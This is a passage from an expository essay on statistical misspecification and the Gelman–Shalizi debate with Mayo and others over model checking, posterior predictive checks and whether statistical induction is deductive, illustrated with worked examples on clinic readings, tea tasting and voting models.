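3. Dividing by n² gives X̄ a variance of about 3σ²/n in a large sample. Its standard deviation is √3, or 1.73, times the σ/√n that the clinic uses.
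4. The interval X̄ ± 1.96σ/√n therefore extends only 1.96/1.73 = 1.13 true standard deviations on either side of X̄.
5. A normal variable lies within 1.13 standard deviations of its mean 74% of the time.

The clinic's "95%" interval misses the true level 26% of the time, about five times as often as it should. More readings narrow the interval but lower its coverage, which falls from about 83% with four readings to 76% with 25 and levels off at 74%. Coverage would be higher or lower with other correlations.

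| Correlation of successive readings | True standard deviation of X̄, relative to the assumed one | Coverage in large samples |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.58 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 49% |

A Bayesian who makes the same assumption gets the same interval. If the readings are independent, the likelihood of μ is proportional to e^(−n(μ − X̄)²/2σ²). A flat prior gives every value of μ the same weight, so the posterior is normal with mean X̄ and standard deviation σ/√n. The 95% credible interval, the central range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, is again X̄ ± 1.96σ/√n. The Bayesian's deduction is as valid as Neyman's, since 95% confidence follows from the prior and the model. But if a doctor reasons this way about thousands of patients, with 95% confidence in each interval, only about 74% of the intervals will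 contain the true value.

Even though the assumption is false, X̄ is still centred on μ and converges on it, so a doctor who only wants a good estimate loses little. But the claimed accuracy of the estimate is wrong.

### Where the posterior goes

The independent model contained the right value of μ, so its estimate could approach that value. In general, a misspecified model contains no true hypothesis, and we can ask which of its false hypotheses a Bayesian will come to believe.

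The answer uses the distance that Schwartz used in her condition for convergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and a hypothesis. Its usual name is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Write d(θ) for the divergence of the hypothesis θ from the truth, per observation, and d* for the smallest divergence in the model. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi draw on results by Robert Berk (1966), Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) and Shalizi (2009). Under fairly mild conditions, the posterior after n observations is roughly proportional to

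p(θ) e^(−n(d(θ) − d*)),

where p(θ) is the prior. The credence in any hypothesis further from the truth than the closest one shrinks exponentially, so the posterior piles up on the closest members of the model. Maximum-likelihood estimates, which use no prior, usually head for the same place.

Suppose a student's chance of a right answer is 0.6, but the experimenter's model allows only 1/2 (guessing) and 3/4 (skill). The divergence of the guessing hypothesis is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 per cup, and that of the skill hypothesis is 0.054. Guessing is closer, so the posterior converges on it. If the student gets 180 cups right out of 300, the likelihood ratio is about 27,000 to 1 in favour of guessing, and the experimenter is more than 99.99% sure that the student cannot taste the difference, when in fact she can, though not very well.

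A Neyman-Pearson test leads to the opposite conclusion from the same answers. A student who is guessing gets 180 or more right about once in 3,000 experiments, so the test correctly rejects guessing at any usual level. But an experimenter who took this to mean that the model's other hypothesis was true would put the student's chance of a right answer at 3/4, which is further from 0.6 than 1/2 is.

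The experimenter's credence converges on guessing if the student's chance is below ln 2/ln 3, about 0.631, and on skill if it is above. At exactly that value, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. The logarithm of the odds then wanders like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, and the experimenter alternates forever between near certainty of skill and near certainty of guessing. Berk showed in 1966 that posteriors can behave like this.

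The closest hypothesis may be right about one quantity and badly wrong about another. Suppose waiting times at the clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and an analyst models them as normal. The closest normal distribution has the correct mean and standard deviation, both one hour. But it assigns a 16% probability to negative waiting times. It also assigns 2.3% to waits of more than three hours, when the true figure is 5%. The model is adequate for planning the average day but dangerous for planning the worst ones. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that misspecification can have anything from no effect to a profound effect on the parameters of scientific interest. They add that the closest hypothesis may not predict best when predictions are scored in other ways.

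They compare the difficulty to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which a principal has to rely on an agent without being able to supervise it fully. Here the agent is an imaginary reasoner, or a piece of software, that assigns probability 1 to the truth lying in the model and learns only by conditionalising. The principal is the statistician, who doubts the model. The agent's calculations cannot represent that doubt, so the statistician has to check the model from outside.

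### Checking a fitted model

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed a division of labour. A Bayesian model gives a joint probability to the data and the parameter, and we can split it into two factors:

P(data and θ) = P(θ | data) × P(data).

The first factor is the posterior, which Box used to estimate θ assuming the model is right. The second is the prior predictive distribution, the probability that the prior and the likelihood together assigned to the data before anyone saw them. Box used it to criticise the model, much as Fisher used a significance test.

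The division matters for the student who got all twenty cups wrong. The experimenter who considered only two hypotheses became convinced that the student was guessing, although the same model gave a score of zero a probability of about 1 in 1.6 million. The posterior compares the two hypotheses only with each other, so the predictive probability is needed to show that neither fits the result.

Prior predictive checks work badly when the prior is vague. For example, a flat prior over every possible blood sugar level gives no probability for the data. The most common check today, according to *The Posterior Predictive Null* (2021), therefore uses the posterior instead. Irwin Guttman (1967) and Donald Rubin (1984) introduced these posterior predictive checks. Gelman, Meng and Stern developed them further in the 1990s and warned that a Bayesian analysis "can be very misleading when the model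 is far from plausible".

1. Fit the model to the data and obtain the posterior.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Use that value to simulate a new data set of the same size as the real one.
4. Calculate some summary T for both data sets, chosen to be sensitive to the kind of failure that would matter.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The proportion of simulated data sets with a T at least as extreme as the real one is the posterior predictive P-value.

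Suppose the student gets the first ten cups wrong and the next ten right, and the experimenter uses a uniform prior over θ. The model treats the order of the answers as irrelevant, so after ten successes in twenty trials it gives her a probability of 1/2 of getting the next cup right. Let T be the number of times her answers switch between right and wrong, which is one in the real data. Only about one in 1,900 data sets simulated from the fitted model has so few switches, so something is wrong with the model. If T were instead the total number of right answers, the check would not detect the problem, because ten is exactly the number expected under the fitted model.

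For the clinic, a sensible T is the correlation between successive readings. With 100 independent readings, its standard deviation is about 0.1, so a value near 0.5 would be clear evidence of dependence. With four readings, a value that large could easily occur by chance. A clinic with four readings per patient could check each patient's data separately, find nothing wrong, and keep using intervals with 83% coverage, because it would have to pool data across patients to find the fault.

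### Income and voting

Gelman and Shalizi's main example comes from Gelman's research on how income affects voting in the United States. He and his colleagues began with a model in which the probability that a person votes Republican depends on that person's state and income:

Pr(Republican vote) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + bx).

Here x is the person's income category, from −2 for the lowest to 2 for the highest, and aₛ is a number for each state s, high in Utah and low in California. The function logit⁻¹ turns any number into a probability, in such a way that moving up one income category multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by the same factor in every state. So the model lets states differ in how Republican they are, but not in how much income matters.

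The researchers plotted the average survey response in each income category of each state beside the fitted curves, and the curves did not match the averages. They then let the slope b vary between states too. In the expanded model, the gap between rich and poor voters was much greater in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The first model could not have revealed this, however much data they had collected, because it assumed no such difference.

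After the 2008 election they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups, and the second model also failed. Months of checking and changing produced a third model, in which the effect of income did not have to follow a smooth curve or even go in one direction. Its fit still looked odd in places. In New York, voters in the second income category seemed to support John McCain far more than those in the neighboring categories. The raw data showed the same pattern, so the natural next step was to look at other surveys.

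The researchers never calculated the probability that any of these models was true. They used Bayesian inference to fit models with many parameters, including separate slopes for states with few respondents, by drawing each state's estimate towards those of the others. They discovered that the model was wrong by looking at graphs.

In an earlier study of state legislatures, a failed model check changed Gelman and Gary King's answer to their main question. They were estimating how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias, and at first assumed that redistricting moved the bias by the same amount in every state. A graph showed a much steeper relation between past and present bias in states that had not redrawn their districts. After adding that difference to the model, they found that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party the bias had favoured, and did little to help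 either side.

### Misspecification tests

Mayo and Spanos approach the same task from the Neyman-Pearson side. In an ordinary test, statisticians assume the model and test which value of the parameter is right. In a misspecification test, which Mayo and Spanos describe as probing outside the model, the hypothesis is the model itself, for example "the readings are independent and identically distributed", and the alternative is every way that could be false.

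Because the alternative is so broad, rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the readings are not independent and identically distributed. For example, the Durbin-Watson statistic is the sum of the squared changes from each residual to the next, divided by the sum of the squared residuals, where a residual is the difference between an observation and its fitted value. The statistic is near 2 for independent readings and near 1 when successive readings have a correlation of 0.5, but it is also low if the analyser's zero drifts upward during the day. If a clinic mistook this drift for autoregressive errors and widened its intervals accordingly, the intervals would still be centred on the wrong values.

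Mayo (2013), in *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, suspects that the voting study took a similar step. The graphs showed that the first model was wrong, but they did not by themselves show that varying slopes were the reason, and Mayo asks how the researchers had ruled out other sources of the misfit. In the blog post *Gelman's response to my comment on Jaynes* (2013), Mayo added that a better fit to the same data gives "no warrant to infer a particular model". The study's history partly supports this worry, because the model with varying slopes later failed too. But the slopes varied in a pattern, being shallower in richer states, and Gelman and Shalizi cite this as a reason to take the variation seriously.

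Mayo's remedy is to list all the model's assumptions and then test them in a suitable order, with tests that do not all rely on the same assumptions. The order matters because the tests have assumptions of their own. A test for normality usually assumes independence, so normally distributed readings can fail it because they are dependent. Similarly, a plot that seems to show the wrong distribution may really show dependence.

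### Is checking deductive?

Gelman and Shalizi describe model checking as part of a deductive method, in which the statistician uses simulation to work out the consequences of the model's assumptions and then sees whether the data conform to them. Working out the consequences is strictly deductive. For example, it follows from the uniform prior and the student's twenty answers that a replication has about one chance in 1,900 of showing so few switches.

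The last stage is different, because the data are only improbable under the model, as Fisher's mice were under his hypothesis, and do not contradict it. Gelman and Shalizi accept that this is not a refutation. They call Popper's rule, that a theory is false if it implies something false, "plainly inadequate" for statistical hypotheses, and they say that extreme P-values provide evidence against a model. Rejecting a model is therefore an ampliative inference, even if everything leading up to it is deduced.

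Mayo therefore objects to describing the cycle of checking as purely deductive, and gives two further reasons. First, a single improbable outcome is not enough to show that a model is false, because any data set is improbable when described in enough detail. Popper himself required evidence of a reproducible effect, and concluding that an anomaly would recur means generalising from observed cases to unobserved ones. Second, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, a theory yields predictions only together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. If a posterior predictive check fails, the fault may lie in the likelihood, the prior or the recording of the data.

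A reader of Gelman's blog made a different objection in the comments on Gelman (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*. The reader argued that calling a model inappropriate means giving it a low probability, at least informally, so checking is a shortcut for a Bayesian comparison with alternatives that nobody has written down. Gelman replied that this might be a fruitful way to see checking, but that it was not what he did, for a technical reason. If a parameter is well estimated, changing its prior from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 to one with a standard deviation of 1,000 will hardly move the estimate. But the new prior spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide, so the probability the model gives to the data falls by a factor of about ten, and so do the odds on the model against any rival. Gelman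 does not want to judge models by a number that depends so heavily on a choice that otherwise makes almost no difference.

### Using the data twice

A posterior predictive check compares the data with simulations from a model already fitted to the same data, so a false model can pass far too easily. In the clinic's model with a flat prior, suppose that T is the average of the readings. The posterior is centred on the observed average, so the simulated averages are too, and half of them exceed it. The P-value is therefore 1/2 for every data set, so the model can never fail this check.

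Other choices of T avoid this problem. The correlation between successive readings depends only on how the readings differ from one another, and under the clinic's model the distribution of those differences is the same for every μ. Having already used the data to estimate μ therefore makes no difference, and the P-value is exactly the one a classical test would give. This supports Mayo's reply to the charge of double counting. Mayo says that we should work out how reusing the data affects the error probabilities, and that it does no harm in properly constructed misspecification tests. For choices of T between the two extremes, posterior predictive P-values tend to be too close to 1/2, and statisticians disagree about whether this makes the checks too weak. One alternative is cross-validation, which checks each part of the data against a model fitted to the rest. Gelman (2007), in *Comment*,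 welcomed a proposal of this kind by M. J. Bayarri and M. E. Castellanos.

Strict Bayesians have another reason to be uneasy about model checking. Robert holds that a Bayesian should in principle use the data only once, to form a posterior over everything unknown, and then base every decision on that posterior. He admits that in practice people search through models and let early results determine which ones they consider next. He also doubts that Mayo and Spanos's methods could detect every departure from a model's assumptions. That seems right, since no check on the first five cups can detect a chance that changes after the fifth.

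### Adequate for the purpose

Gelman and Shalizi say that everyone in the social sciences agrees that all the models are false, and that anyone could reject any of them with enough data. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman says that the goal of checking a model is to learn how it fails, since we already know that it is false. Following the philosopher Ronald Giere, he and Shalizi say that a scientist who uses a model claims only that the world resembles it "closely enough, in the respects which matter to us". On the Neyman-Pearson side, Mayo and Spanos similarly say that a model that survives stringent tests is adequate for testing the original hypothesis.

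The clinic's readings show that a test can reject an adequate model and fail to reject an inadequate one. If successive readings have a correlation of 0.05, then 10,000 of them will reveal it clearly, because the observed correlation will be about five standard deviations from zero. But the 95% interval still has a coverage of 94%, and hardly any patient would be worse off if the clinic ignored the dependence. With a correlation of 0.5 and only four readings, a test will probably miss the dependence, although the coverage is only 83%. We therefore need to know how much a given departure would distort the conclusion we want to draw, which a P-value does not measure.

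Mayo thinks Gelman and Shalizi should make more of this point than they do. Even if every model of the bending of light by gravity is strictly false, it is true that radio observations of the bending are anomalous for Newton's theory, as astronomers have known since the 1970s. So false models do not make every statistical conclusion false. Gelman and Shalizi themselves rely on some true conclusions, since they want to find out whether a misspecification is bad enough to put an inference "in trouble", and that question has a right answer.

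In an abstract that Mayo (2016) reproduces in *Gelman at the PSA*, Gelman also made the stronger claim that the success of elaborate models whose assumptions are "certainly wrong" is a sign of how powerful deduction is. This is hard to accept as it stands, because deduction from false premises can lead to true or false conclusions. If the voting models gave good estimates, that must be partly because they resembled American voters closely enough, so deduction alone does not explain their success. Deduction has the more modest role of showing exactly what the assumptions imply, and therefore where to look for problems.

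### The five comments and the rejoinder

The *British Journal of Mathematical and Statistical Psychology* published Gelman and Shalizi's paper in 2013 with five comments, including one by Mayo. Gelman and Shalizi attacked the view that Bayesian statistics amounts to calculating the probabilities of rival models. None of the commentators defended that view, but they disagreed about what should replace it.

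The psychologist John Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that analysts must look for misfit, but thinks the posterior predictive P-value is too ambiguous to be worth calculating. He wants a more Bayesian replacement. He generated 50 points from a gentle curve with occasional wild values, and fitted a straight line with normal errors. A plot showed that the line missed both the curve and the wild values. To measure the curvature, he added the residuals of the leftmost and rightmost points and subtracted those of the two middle ones. The P-value was 0.116, too large to reject the straight line. He then fitted a model with a curvature term and heavier-tailed errors. The estimated curvature was 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26, so the line was clearly wrong.

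Next Kruschke looked for a flaw in the correct model. He noticed that the outliers seemed to twist around the centre of the plot, and devised a statistic to measure the twist. The P-value was 0.032, small enough by the usual convention to reject the model that had produced the data. A researcher can therefore reject a model by trying new statistics until one gives a small enough P-value, or keep it by stopping before then. Kruschke advises skipping the P-value, expanding the model to include the suspected pattern, and estimating the pattern's size.

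The examples are good warnings, although neither is quite as damaging as it looks. The first statistic used only four of the 50 points and had little power. The second broke the rule, which Neyman credited to Borel, that the choice of test must not depend on the data. Kruschke's own method also begins with an informal check, since the idea of curvature came from looking at the plot. He replies that noticing a pattern may itself be Bayesian inference by the brain. For example, people see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump and one that is lighter at the bottom as a hollow, apparently because they expect light to come from above.

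Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, concede that Kruschke may be right about this. They imagine a computer program that does Bayesian data analysis on its own. It could fit models and perhaps expand them by combining standard parts, but it would need something like a little person inside to look at the simulations and judge whether they resembled the data. They do not share his wish to penalise complicated models. If a simple model beats a complicated one, they would rather build another complicated model that captures what the simple one got right.

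Two of the other comments concern the prior. Gelman and Shalizi treat it as a testable part of the model that need not express anyone's beliefs. They compare it to a regularisation device, which keeps estimates from fitting the noise in the data. In the voting model, for example, it pulls the estimate for a small state towards those for the other states. Mayo asks what it would mean for such a prior to fail a test, since it might represent false beliefs or might merely have proved inconvenient. Mayo would test the likelihood before the prior.

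In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) share the criticism of the usual story but want to keep Bayesian confirmation theory, the account of how evidence raises and lowers the probabilities of hypotheses, as the central method. Their humble Bayesian checks models and asks whether the resulting inferences can reasonably support conclusions about the real world. They object that if a prior is only a device, it is unclear what the posterior means, or why simulations drawn from it should be a fair test of anything. Gelman and Shalizi had argued that strong assumptions are useful because they give the data more chances to refute the model. In reply, they admit that they lose some of those chances by not committing to their priors. They still refuse to compare models by their posterior probabilities, for the reason Gelman gave his reader.

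According to Borsboom and Haig (2013), in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, Bayesian philosophy is mainly about choosing between theories, whereas a statistical model is often only indirectly related to any theory. In the voting study, for example, the researchers gave up the assumption of equal slopes without having to reject any theory of politics. Borsboom and Haig also wanted an account of how scientists build and confirm models, as well as how they criticise them, and the rejoinder acknowledges that its authors have none.

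Gelman and Shalizi make their largest concessions to Mayo and to the statistician Stephen Senn. Mayo had objected that they did not explain how to decide whether a discrepancy between data and simulations is significant, or what to do about it. They reply that they are still struggling with this in their applied work. By their account, Senn (2013), in *Comment on Gelman and Shalizi*, liked that work but pointed out that they could have obtained similar results without Bayesian methods. He also raised a problem for anyone who checks models. If we choose a model because it fits the data, its error rates differ from those of the whole procedure, which includes choosing the model.

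The clinic would face this problem too. Suppose it tests each patient's readings for dependence, then uses the ordinary interval if it finds none and a wider one otherwise. The ordinary interval has 95% coverage when the readings are independent, and the wider one has 95% coverage when their correlation is 0.5. These figures don't give the coverage of the clinic's whole procedure, because that also depends on how often the test picks the wrong interval. Gelman and Shalizi say they do not know how much this matters in general, and suggest studying simple cases in which a fixed rule decides when to stop revising the model.

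## The argument that assumptions guarantee statistical inductions

The coverage of the clinic's interval, the experimenter's posterior and Doob's convergence theorem all follow from an assumed model. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi use this dependence to argue against the common view that classical statisticians test hypotheses deductively, while Bayesians learn inductively as evidence accumulates in the posterior. They think the two schools are alike in this respect. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

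1. If induction is any inference from particular observations to general claims, then frequentist statistics is inductive, and so is almost any habit of guessing and revising.
2. Anyone who calls Bayesian inference inductive in a way that frequentist statistics is not must therefore have a stronger standard in mind. The natural one is that good inductions from true observations reach the truth, at least as the evidence grows.
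3. Updating by Bayes' theorem is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this standard.
4. Theorems that a procedure meets the standard are deductions from probabilistic assumptions that link future events to past data.
5. So statistical inductions are "deductively guaranteed by the probabilistic assumptions of stochastic models". This applies equally to both schools, and it makes them "not very inductive at all".

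### The premises

To support the first premise, Gelman and Shalizi describe two odd procedures. In one, a statistician picks a model at random, keeps it until its accumulated error gets too big, and then picks another at random. This could work surprisingly well, because bad models accumulate error quickly, so the statistician would spend most of the time with a fairly good one. In the other, the statistician picks a new value of θ whenever the last digits of the data add up to 13. Both procedures go from particular data to a general claim, and the second is absurd.

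This does not count against a definition that only classifies inferences. A gambler who expects red after a long run of black is still making an inductive inference, though a bad one. But the argument depends only on the narrower point that the definition does not distinguish Bayesians from others, which seems right.

The second premise is more doubtful, because a standard that concerns only the limit is very lenient. An experimenter could report that θ is 1/2 after each of the first million cups, whatever the answers, and report the observed proportion after each later cup. This procedure is consistent, but nobody would call the first million reports good inductions.

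Gelman and Shalizi consider one alternative standard, conformity to axioms of rational belief and choice such as Savage's. They reply that the new beliefs then follow deductively from the axioms, the prior and the data. They add that any learning procedure a computer can carry out satisfies some set of axioms, so we would need to know that Savage's axioms lead to good results, which brings back the standard of reaching the truth. This reply is a little hasty, because Savage meant his axioms to be appealing in themselves. But an experimenter who thinks that mistakes become due can satisfy them too, so satisfying them does not show that someone is learning successfully.

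Another possible standard is that an inductive inference should measure how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, as Carnap wanted inductive logic to do. Bayesians meet this standard better than Neyman, since they can assign probabilities to claims about the student's skill given her answers. But they deduce those probabilities from the prior and the model. This standard would therefore weaken the claim that the two schools are on a par, but not the claim that their results are deductions.

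The third premise is well supported. Freedman's priors cover the truth, yet updating on them still leads away from it, so updating is not sufficient for converging on the truth. It is not necessary either, because the observed proportion of right answers converges on a constant chance without any prior. Gelman and Shalizi add that every proof of Bayesian consistency they know of assumes that some non-Bayesian procedure is consistent, or assumes something that entails this. The proof of Doob's theorem for the tea experiment is an example, because it relies on the proportion of right answers converging on θ.

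The fourth premise has some apparent exceptions. Bounds such as Hoeffding's hold for any shape of distribution, but they still assume independence or something like it. Regret bounds assume nothing about how the data arise, but they only compare forecasts that people have already made. So the premise holds in a slightly narrower form, which is that a theorem gives information about unobserved cases only if it assumes some link between them and the observed ones.

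People can sometimes make the linking assumption true by their own actions. Gelman and Shalizi's most direct example is random sampling, which lets us learn about people we have not sampled. Suppose a student has tasted 1,000 cups, a sealed envelope for each cup records whether she was right, and the experimenter opens 100 envelopes at random. Whatever the pattern of her answers, at least 95% of the possible sets of 100 envelopes have a proportion of right answers within ten percentage points of the proportion in all 1,000. This holds even if she tired or learned as she went, so nobody has to assume that her chance of being right was constant. The experimenter needs only to give every set of 100 the same chance of selection. But the method does not work for cup 1,001, because nobody can draw a random sample from cups that do not yet exist.

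### What the assumptions guarantee

The argument's conclusion could mean that the assumptions guarantee a theorem, the reliability of a procedure or the truth of a hypothesis.

The theorem is a conditional statement about what happens if the clinic's readings fit the model, so it holds even if the assumptions are false, for example because the analyser is broken.

To conclude that the clinic's own procedure has 95% coverage, we also need the readings to behave as the model describes. When successive readings had a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gave 74% coverage. So the assumptions do guarantee the procedure's reliability, and they are indispensable.

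In the Bayesian view, the assumptions guarantee the value of the posterior. With a prior of 1/3 for skill and 2/3 for guessing, thirteen right answers out of thirteen give a posterior for skill of 0.99. Given the premises, this is how strongly the experimenter should believe in the student's skill, even if the student is guessing. With a large sample, a true model and finitely many parameters, the two kinds of guarantee roughly agree, since a 95% credible interval then has about 95% coverage. But Gelman and Shalizi warn that in models with infinitely many parameters, a correctly calculated posterior may be a poor guide to how often the procedure is right.

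None of this entails that the hypothesis is true. Suppose a student is guessing and gets thirteen cups right, which has a chance of 1 in 8,192. Every premise is then true: the experimenter has the stated prior, the answers are independent, the student's chance of a right answer is constant and is one of the two the model allows, and she got thirteen right. But she has no skill, so the step from "the posterior for skill is 0.99" to "she has skill" is ampliative.

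The assumptions of a Neyman-Pearson test don't guarantee its verdict either. Mayo and Cox list three explanations of a small P-value: the hypothesis is false, the basis of the test is flawed, or an extreme result occurred by chance. If we grant the model's assumptions, we can rule out the second explanation but not the third.

There is an exception when a hypothesis makes the data impossible. Romeijn imagines a pear that came from one of two farms, whose pears have the following colours.

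| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's farm | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Lisa's farm | 40% | 30% | 30% |

If the pear is red, we can deduce from the table that it came from Lisa's farm. If it is green, we can use a test that rejects Maria's farm on seeing a red or green pear, which has a significance level of 5% and a power of 70%. We then reject Maria's farm. But one in twenty of her pears is green, so a green pear is consistent with both farms and we cannot deduce which one it came from. Romeijn therefore says that the test can be read as an ampliative inference.

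Gelman and Shalizi's phrase is thus correct only for some conclusions. If a statistical induction is the claim that a procedure converges on the truth, or that a posterior has a certain value, the assumptions guarantee it, but it adds nothing to what the assumptions and the data already entail. The claim that this student has skill goes beyond what they entail, so the assumptions do not guarantee it.

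Convergence does not guarantee that the conclusion of an actual experiment is true, because every experimenter stops after finitely many cups. In *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017), the philosopher Franz Huber argues that we can justify induction deductively, and without circularity, relative to a particular goal. Given the model, a consistency theorem justifies induction in this way for anyone whose goal is to reach the truth eventually, but an experimenter who wants to know about this student today has a different goal.

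### The lottery paradox

The philosopher Henry Kyburg found a difficulty with rules meant to close the gap, such as accepting any hypothesis whose probability is at least 0.99. It is now known as the lottery paradox. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win.

1. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.99, so the rule tells us to accept that it will lose.
2. The same is true of every other ticket.
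3. If we accept each of several claims, we should accept all of them together. So we should accept that all 100 tickets will lose.
4. But we also accept that one ticket will win, which contradicts this.

A stricter threshold does not help. If we require a probability of 0.9999, the paradox returns with 10,000 tickets.

Statisticians who accept hypotheses one at a time face a similar problem. Suppose the clinic measures 1,000 patients and accepts that each patient's 95% interval contains the true level. If the model is true, the clinic should expect about 50 intervals to be wrong, and the probability that all of them are right is about 5 in 10²³. If it combines what it has accepted and concludes that all 1,000 intervals are right, it believes something that is almost certainly false.

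Kyburg gave up the third step. On his view, we may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose without accepting that they all will. This avoids the contradiction, but we can no longer freely combine accepted claims as premises in further arguments, which is much of the point of accepting them. Kyburg's system, evidential probability, deals with this by keeping track of risk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each statistical hypothesis has a confidence level, and logical rules determine how the levels pass from premises to conclusions.

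Another response is to stop at the probability of 0.99 and never accept a hypothesis. This is enough for someone who only wants to bet on the student's next cup. It fits less well with how scientists write, since they usually assert their results and build on them without attaching a probability to each.

Neyman's idea of acceptance avoids the paradox more easily, because accepting a hypothesis only means deciding to act in a certain way. The clinic can treat each patient according to that patient's interval and set aside money for the 50 mistakes it expects. These actions are compatible, whereas the beliefs "every interval is right" and "about 50 intervals are wrong" are not. The drawback is that the clinic draws no conclusion about any particular patient's blood sugar.

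### The triviality objection

The objection so far has been that the assumptions guarantee too little. Another objection is that the guarantee is worthless even where it exists, because any argument becomes valid if we add a strong enough premise.

David Miller, a philosopher who worked with Popper, examines such repairs in *A Hoard of Hidden Assumptions* (2019). If the argument from a premise A to a conclusion C is invalid, the logically weakest premise that makes it valid is the conditional "if A, then C". For the inference from someone's five right answers to a sixth, this conditional is the claim that Miller and Popper discussed in 1983, "either she did not get the first five right, or she gets the sixth right". Once she has got the first five right, this claim is exactly as doubtful as the conclusion it supports. Another premise of the same form would make her five right answers entail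 that it will rain tomorrow.

It is also hard to tell which missing premise somebody was relying on. Some critical thinking textbooks recommend a "negative test", by which a claim B is the missing assumption only if the original premise and the denial of B together entail the denial of the conclusion. The claim "she gets the sixth cup right if and only if she got the first five right" passes this test. Yet nobody who expects a sixth right answer has this in mind, since it implies that a student who got four of the first five right will get the sixth wrong. Miller proves that, except in extreme cases, other claims pass too, even if we also require that B does not entail the conclusion by itself and that the denial of B does not entail the denial of the conclusion by itself.

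Hitchcock (1998), in *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?*, goes further and doubts that people leave premises unstated nearly as often as logicians suppose. These doubts matter less in statistics, because statisticians usually write their models down. Neyman's researcher begins with an explicit family of models, so nobody has to guess the assumptions.

A statistical model also differs from a conditional made up to fit the conclusion. The experimenter can state before the tasting that the cups are independent and the chance is constant. These assumptions have many consequences besides the one at issue, such as how often the answers should switch between right and wrong, so people can find out if they are false. In cases like the sealed envelopes, the experimenter can even make the assumptions true.

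The triviality objection is nevertheless right that a valid argument gives us reason to believe its conclusion only if we have reason to believe its premises. An experimenter who assumes that θ is either 1/2 or 3/4 can calculate the posterior correctly for a student whose θ is 0.6, and still become certain of something false.

### The deductivist reply

*The Problem of Missing Premises* defines deductivism as the view that all good arguments are deductively valid. Taken at face value, it implies that most ordinary reasoning is bad. The philosopher Alan Musgrave, who defends deductivism, avoids this result by treating such reasoning as enthymemes, arguments with an unstated premise.

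One example in Musgrave's *Popper and Hypothetico-deductivism* (2011) is the argument that American cars are better than Japanese cars, so Cadillacs are better than Japanese cars. This is invalid as it stands, and adding the premise that Cadillacs are American is more sensible than inventing a special "automobile logic" in which it is valid. Another of his examples is "Herbert is a bachelor, therefore he is unhappy". Adding the premise that bachelors are unhappy would make this valid, but that premise looks very dubious once it is written down.

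For a deductivist, it is not a problem that arguments are easy to make valid, because the purpose is to expose the premises that people ought to criticise. Exposing premises is useful in the clinic. A technician who knows only the rule "take the average, plus or minus 1.96σ/√n" has no prompt to look for correlated readings, but if the argument for the interval includes the premise that the readings are independent, somebody may ask whether they are.

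Exposing a premise does not give anyone a reason to believe it. In *Responses*, Musgrave (2006) answers by distinguishing the act of believing from the thing believed. If we try to show that a hypothesis is false and fail, we have not shown that it is true, but we have a reason to think it true for now. On this basis he holds that deductive logic is the only logic we need. The experimenter could reason as follows.

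1. If serious attempts to show that a hypothesis is false have failed, it is reasonable to believe it for now.
2. Serious attempts to show that the hypothesis "the student has some skill" is false have failed.
3. So it is reasonable to believe for now that she has some skill.

This argument is valid, but its conclusion is about what the experimenter may believe, not about whether the student has any tasting skill. Musgrave accepts that a reasonable belief may be false. Mayo and Cox's principle of evidence had a similar result, since there can be good evidence that a student has skill even when the student is guessing.

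The lottery is awkward for this view too. Nobody can show that any particular ticket will win, so it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although one of these beliefs must be false. This might not trouble Musgrave, who grants that testimony can make even a contradictory belief reasonable. But then a reasonable belief is not always a safe premise for further argument.

### Inductive in use, deductive in form

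Mayo and Cox call frequentist statistics a theory of inductive inference, a description they take from Neyman, although he was attached to the idea of inductive behaviour. For them, an inference is inductive if its conclusion is "evidence transcending", meaning that the evidence does not entail it. Only the evidence counts as a premise, while the model is part of the background and supplies the error rates.

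Romeijn, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on statistics, describes Bayesian inference differently. He considers it inductive in use, because it takes statisticians from data to predictions and general hypotheses, but non-ampliative in form, because he counts the prior and the likelihoods as premises that already contain everything in the conclusion. He quotes the logician Jaakko Hintikka, who held that once we spell out its tacit assumptions, inductive inference "becomes in principle a species of deductive inference". Romeijn presents this as a way of reconstructing statistical procedures that clarifies their assumptions, not as a discovery of their real nature.

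He reconstructs Neyman-Pearson tests in the same way, by adding a range of prior probabilities. Suppose that, before seeing the pear, we put the probability that it came from Maria's farm between 1/4 and 3/4. We then learn only that the test has rejected her farm, which happens with probability 5% if the pear is hers and 70% if it is Lisa's. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is Maria's is now between about 2% and 18%. People often misread a significance level of 5% as a 5% probability that the rejected hypothesis is true. Here that would be correct only if the prior probability were about 0.42, so the misreading implicitly assumes that prior.

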